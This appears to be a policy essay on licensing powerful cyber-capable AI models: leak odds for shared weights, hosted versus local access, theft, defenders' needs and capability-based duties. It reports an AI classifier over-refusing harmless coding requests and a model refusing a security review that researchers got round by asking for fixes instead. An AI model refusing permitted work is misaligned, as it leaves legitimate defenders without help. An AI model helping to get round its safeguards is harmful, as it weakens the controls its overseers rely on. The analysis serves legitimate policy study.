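A licensee has agreed to terms, and the provider of a hosted model can enforce many of them. A cybersecurity plan from OpenAI aims for "controlled acceleration", which means giving trusted defenders advanced capabilities quickly while keeping safeguards, monitoring and the power to intervene. According to TechInformed, OpenAI could respond to a suspicious account by blocking more of its requests, cutting its quota, making the user prove their identity again, moving the account to a lower tier or closing it.

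Most of these controls stop working if the recipient runs the weights on its own machines. A leak of any one approved copy can then put the model permanently out of the licensor's control.

The risk of a leak can grow quickly with the number of recipients. For example, if each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking the weights in any year, the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients that year would be 1 − 0.99^*n*.

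| Recipients | Chance of a leak within one year | Chance of a leak within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 39% |
| 20 | 18% | 87% |
| 100 | 63% | More than 99.9% |

The 1% is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the true figure, so the pattern is more informative than the numbers. To keep the total risk from 100 recipients as low as the risk from five, the licensor would have to make each recipient 20 times safer, cutting its chance of a leak from 1% to 0.05% a year.

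Real recipients would differ in how secure they are. If nine each had a 0.1% chance of a leak and the tenth had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11%, nearly all of it from the tenth. A licensor would therefore reduce the risk much more by refusing the least secure recipient, or fixing its security, than by making small improvements at the others.

The risks also wouldn't be fully independent, since many recipients would use the same software and suppliers. That would lower the 63%, because if a shared flaw exposed several recipients at once, the leaks would cluster in fewer years and more years would pass without one.

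Now suppose the 100 recipients have only revocable accounts on the provider's servers, each with a 1% yearly chance that an outsider gets in. The chance of at least one intrusion is still 63%, but an intruder can use the model only until the provider notices. The Discord group that got into Mythos Preview had access for about two weeks. If detection always took that long, the 100 accounts would lead to roughly two weeks of unauthorised use per year on average, compared with about one day if the provider noticed within a day.

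Someone could still steal the provider's copy of the weights, but adding customers would not create more copies. The intruder would also keep any exploits the model had written before the provider closed the account. Even so, revocable access is a large improvement because it makes a permanent loss temporary.

Authorisation does not make intrusions rare if there are enough accounts. OpenAI announced in April that it was expanding its programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. With 3,000 accounts and the same assumptions, there would be 30 intrusions a year. On average, slightly more than one would be under way at any time, and at least one unapproved person would have access about two-thirds of the time. At that scale, fast detection and limits on what each account can do matter at least as much as careful vetting.

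OpenAI warns that it may limit its more permissive models for customers whose data it does not keep, or who use the models through another company's platform, because it knows less about who they are and what they want. This is sensible, but the limits would affect the many government customers who require such privacy. Conditions on a hosted model work well only if the customer lets the provider see how it uses the model.

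### Theft removes safeguards and accountability

All else being equal, someone who steals a model's weights is more dangerous than a licensed company. The thief gets the model without the developer's classifiers, and nobody knows whom to hold responsible, whereas the company has given its name and has something to lose.

In practice, authorised users often have weaker safeguards. Approved partners use Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity filters, Claude Gov's monitor cannot block a prompt, and many AI laws exempt government users. An intelligence agency running a model on its own network may have no more technical safeguards than a foreign agency with a stolen copy. The remaining difference is that courts, legislators and the lawful agency's own staff may object to what it does, which is valuable mainly in countries where officials obey judges.

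Whether theft is worse also depends on how much computing power, data and authority the harm requires. A criminal may need only one working exploit, or one set of instructions for making a pathogen, so even a thief with few resources could be very dangerous with a stolen model.

Mass surveillance is different. A government might want a model to read 10,000 tokens of records about each of 300 million people, a total of three trillion tokens. A thief with one server that reads 20,000 tokens a second would need almost five years. A ministry with 1,000 such servers would finish in under two days. These figures are also illustrative. The ministry would already have many of the records, the legal power to demand more, and police to act on the results. Its lawful use of the model could be far worse for the public than the theft.

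But a thief can also be a government. A foreign intelligence service that steals weights may have its own data centres, and it does not answer to anyone in the country it is spying on. In that case, the premise is probably right. The risk of such a theft is a strong reason to protect weights at the highest security levels, but a powerful lawful holder can still be dangerous.

Licensing also adds to the risk of theft, because each licensed copy of the weights is another copy that could be stolen. A fair assessment of licensing has to count this risk as well as any misuse by the licensees.

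Theft makes less difference with hosted models. Someone who steals an approved partner's login for Mythos 5 gets the same model with the same filters removed, and Anthropic still logs the traffic. The theft bypasses vetting, which matters, but it removes no other safeguards, and Anthropic can still end the session.

### What tight licensing costs defenders

The opposite worry is that strict licensing takes useful tools away from people who protect computer systems. Security leaders from companies such as Adobe, Zoom and Sophos argued this in an open letter against the June order, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that the letter had grown to nearly 150 signatories by 16 June. Its organiser, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, feared that the order would set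 a precedent against American models doing any defensive security research.

CEPA's account of the Amazon test shows how hard it is to restrict only attackers. Researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked the models to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked for fixes to the code. Programmers routinely make this request, but a repair reveals where the flaw was. A filter that reliably hid flaws from attackers would therefore also stop some people from repairing their own software.

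Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's findings, thought any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. She was at least partly right, since the classifier that Anthropic added in June rejected more harmless coding requests. Other experts feared that developers would remove cyber skills from their models to avoid punishment, but there is little sign of that so far. GPT-6 Astra, for example, could break into a simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to breach.

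Delay may be unusually harmful at the moment. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months and described a "limited window" for strengthening defences. If that is right, a defender who waits weeks for a licence could miss much of that window.

It is less clear how much defenders gain from having the best model. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs found with Mythos Preview in a single release. But by late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, and only 97 of those flaws, or about 6%, had been patched. Some of the reports were probably recent, so the projects may eventually fix a larger share. Still, Krikorian concludes that the scarce resource is the capacity to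 sort through reports and make repairs.

That somewhat weakens the case for giving every defender a powerful bug-finder. A volunteer with 30 unfixed flaws gains little from learning about another. A model that also writes and tests fixes would help more. OpenAI reports that its Codex Security tool has helped fix more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities.

Some organisations could not use such a tool even with permission. Woodward and Rogoyski discuss "trailing-edge" bodies, which have little money and old computer systems, and which face stronger attackers but cannot adopt AI defences. A small hospital like this would probably benefit more if the maker of its software had access to Mythos 5 than if the hospital did.

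One way to help defenders without approving everyone is to map the software supply chain and find out whose access matters most, as *Asymmetry by Design* proposes. If a few hundred maintainers and suppliers write the code that millions of organisations depend on, giving them hosted access could produce much of the benefit with a manageable number of accounts. The June order did badly by this test because it targeted users by nationality, and people all over the world maintain important open-source software.

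The signatories' recommendations are mostly compatible with licensing. According to Defense One (2026), they asked regulators to consult industry and academia, make AI rules through a democratic process, and enforce those rules openly while giving companies time to fix problems. A licensing system that followed these recommendations would answer much of their complaint if it were also fast.

### Rules that follow the capability

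Another approach is to base the rules on what a model can do, regardless of who holds it. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only who can use it easily. According to the article, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle matched some of Mythos Preview's results within weeks by running several older open models on the same code. These matches probably overstate how far the capability had spread, because a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced it.

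Krikorian cites more persuasive evidence from a simulated multi-step attack run by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance. A rule covering only one company's model would have missed another that was about as dangerous.

R Street concludes that the United States should restrict less and put more into testing and voluntary guidance. Its point about capability is also compatible with a stricter conclusion. If a model above some threshold is dangerous, then everyone who holds it, whether a developer, a licensed bank or an intelligence agency, could have the same duties to protect the weights, keep the model contained, record how people use it and report serious incidents. The AI Diffusion Rule took a step in this direction by applying security conditions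 to recipients in allied countries.

Rules of this kind would cover powerful lawful holders and well-meaning but careless ones, two dangers that approval by status tends to miss. They would also leave officials less room for favouritism, because a test result would trigger the duties.

A thief would ignore the rules, but the rules would make the model harder to steal. Measuring capability is a more serious problem. GLM-5.3 looked close to the leading closed models in some cyber tests and well behind in others, so the choice of test could decide whether the rules covered it. Intelligence agencies would also refuse to show their prompts to an ordinary regulator. Inspectors with security clearances who reported to a court or legislature would be a reasonable substitute, but only if the agency could not choose or dismiss them.

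A rule based only on capability would also be too blunt for deciding who gets access, because it would have to accept or refuse a hospital's security team and a ransomware gang alike. It makes more sense to base access on the holder's identity and purpose, and to base the holder's duties on the model's capability. A bank or an agency approved to use Mythos 5 would then still have to protect the model and have its use independently reviewed.

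### Where the argument holds

The four premises do better for some kinds of transfer than for others.

| What moves | Does the holder matter? | Can governments choose well? | Do conditions last? | Is theft worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, including its power and competence | For a few well-known recipients | Only as far as the recipient allows | Usually, except for some harms that need a large organisation |
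| Hosted access | Yes | Often well enough, because the provider can correct mistakes | Yes, if the provider can see how people use the model | Yes, but the provider can limit the damage |
| Individual outputs | Yes | Only for the first recipient | Hardly at all | Only because the new holder may be worse |
| Know-how | Yes, mainly for organisations that can afford to train a model | For a few well-known recipients | Mostly through contracts and secrecy rules | Usually, but there are no built-in safeguards to lose |

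The argument for lighter treatment is strongest for hosted access that the provider can monitor and withdraw. A government can approve many defenders quickly under those conditions because a mistaken approval can be reversed. It should be slower to approve a customer that both wants an unfiltered model and refuses monitoring.

The argument supports transferring weights only to a few recipients whose security is at least as good as the developer's. This conflicts with the advice to share frontier systems among several parties so that no small group can use them to seize power. Hosted access partly resolves the conflict because many parties can use a model without each having a copy. But the company running the servers, and any government that can give it orders, could still end the others' access.

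An exploit works the same way for a thief as for an approved agency, so requiring permission to transfer an individual output is useful mainly for choosing who receives it first. To control transfers of know-how, officials can concentrate on the few organisations with the chips and engineers to build a frontier model. Many of these are large companies or states, which an outside licensor would find hardest to restrain.
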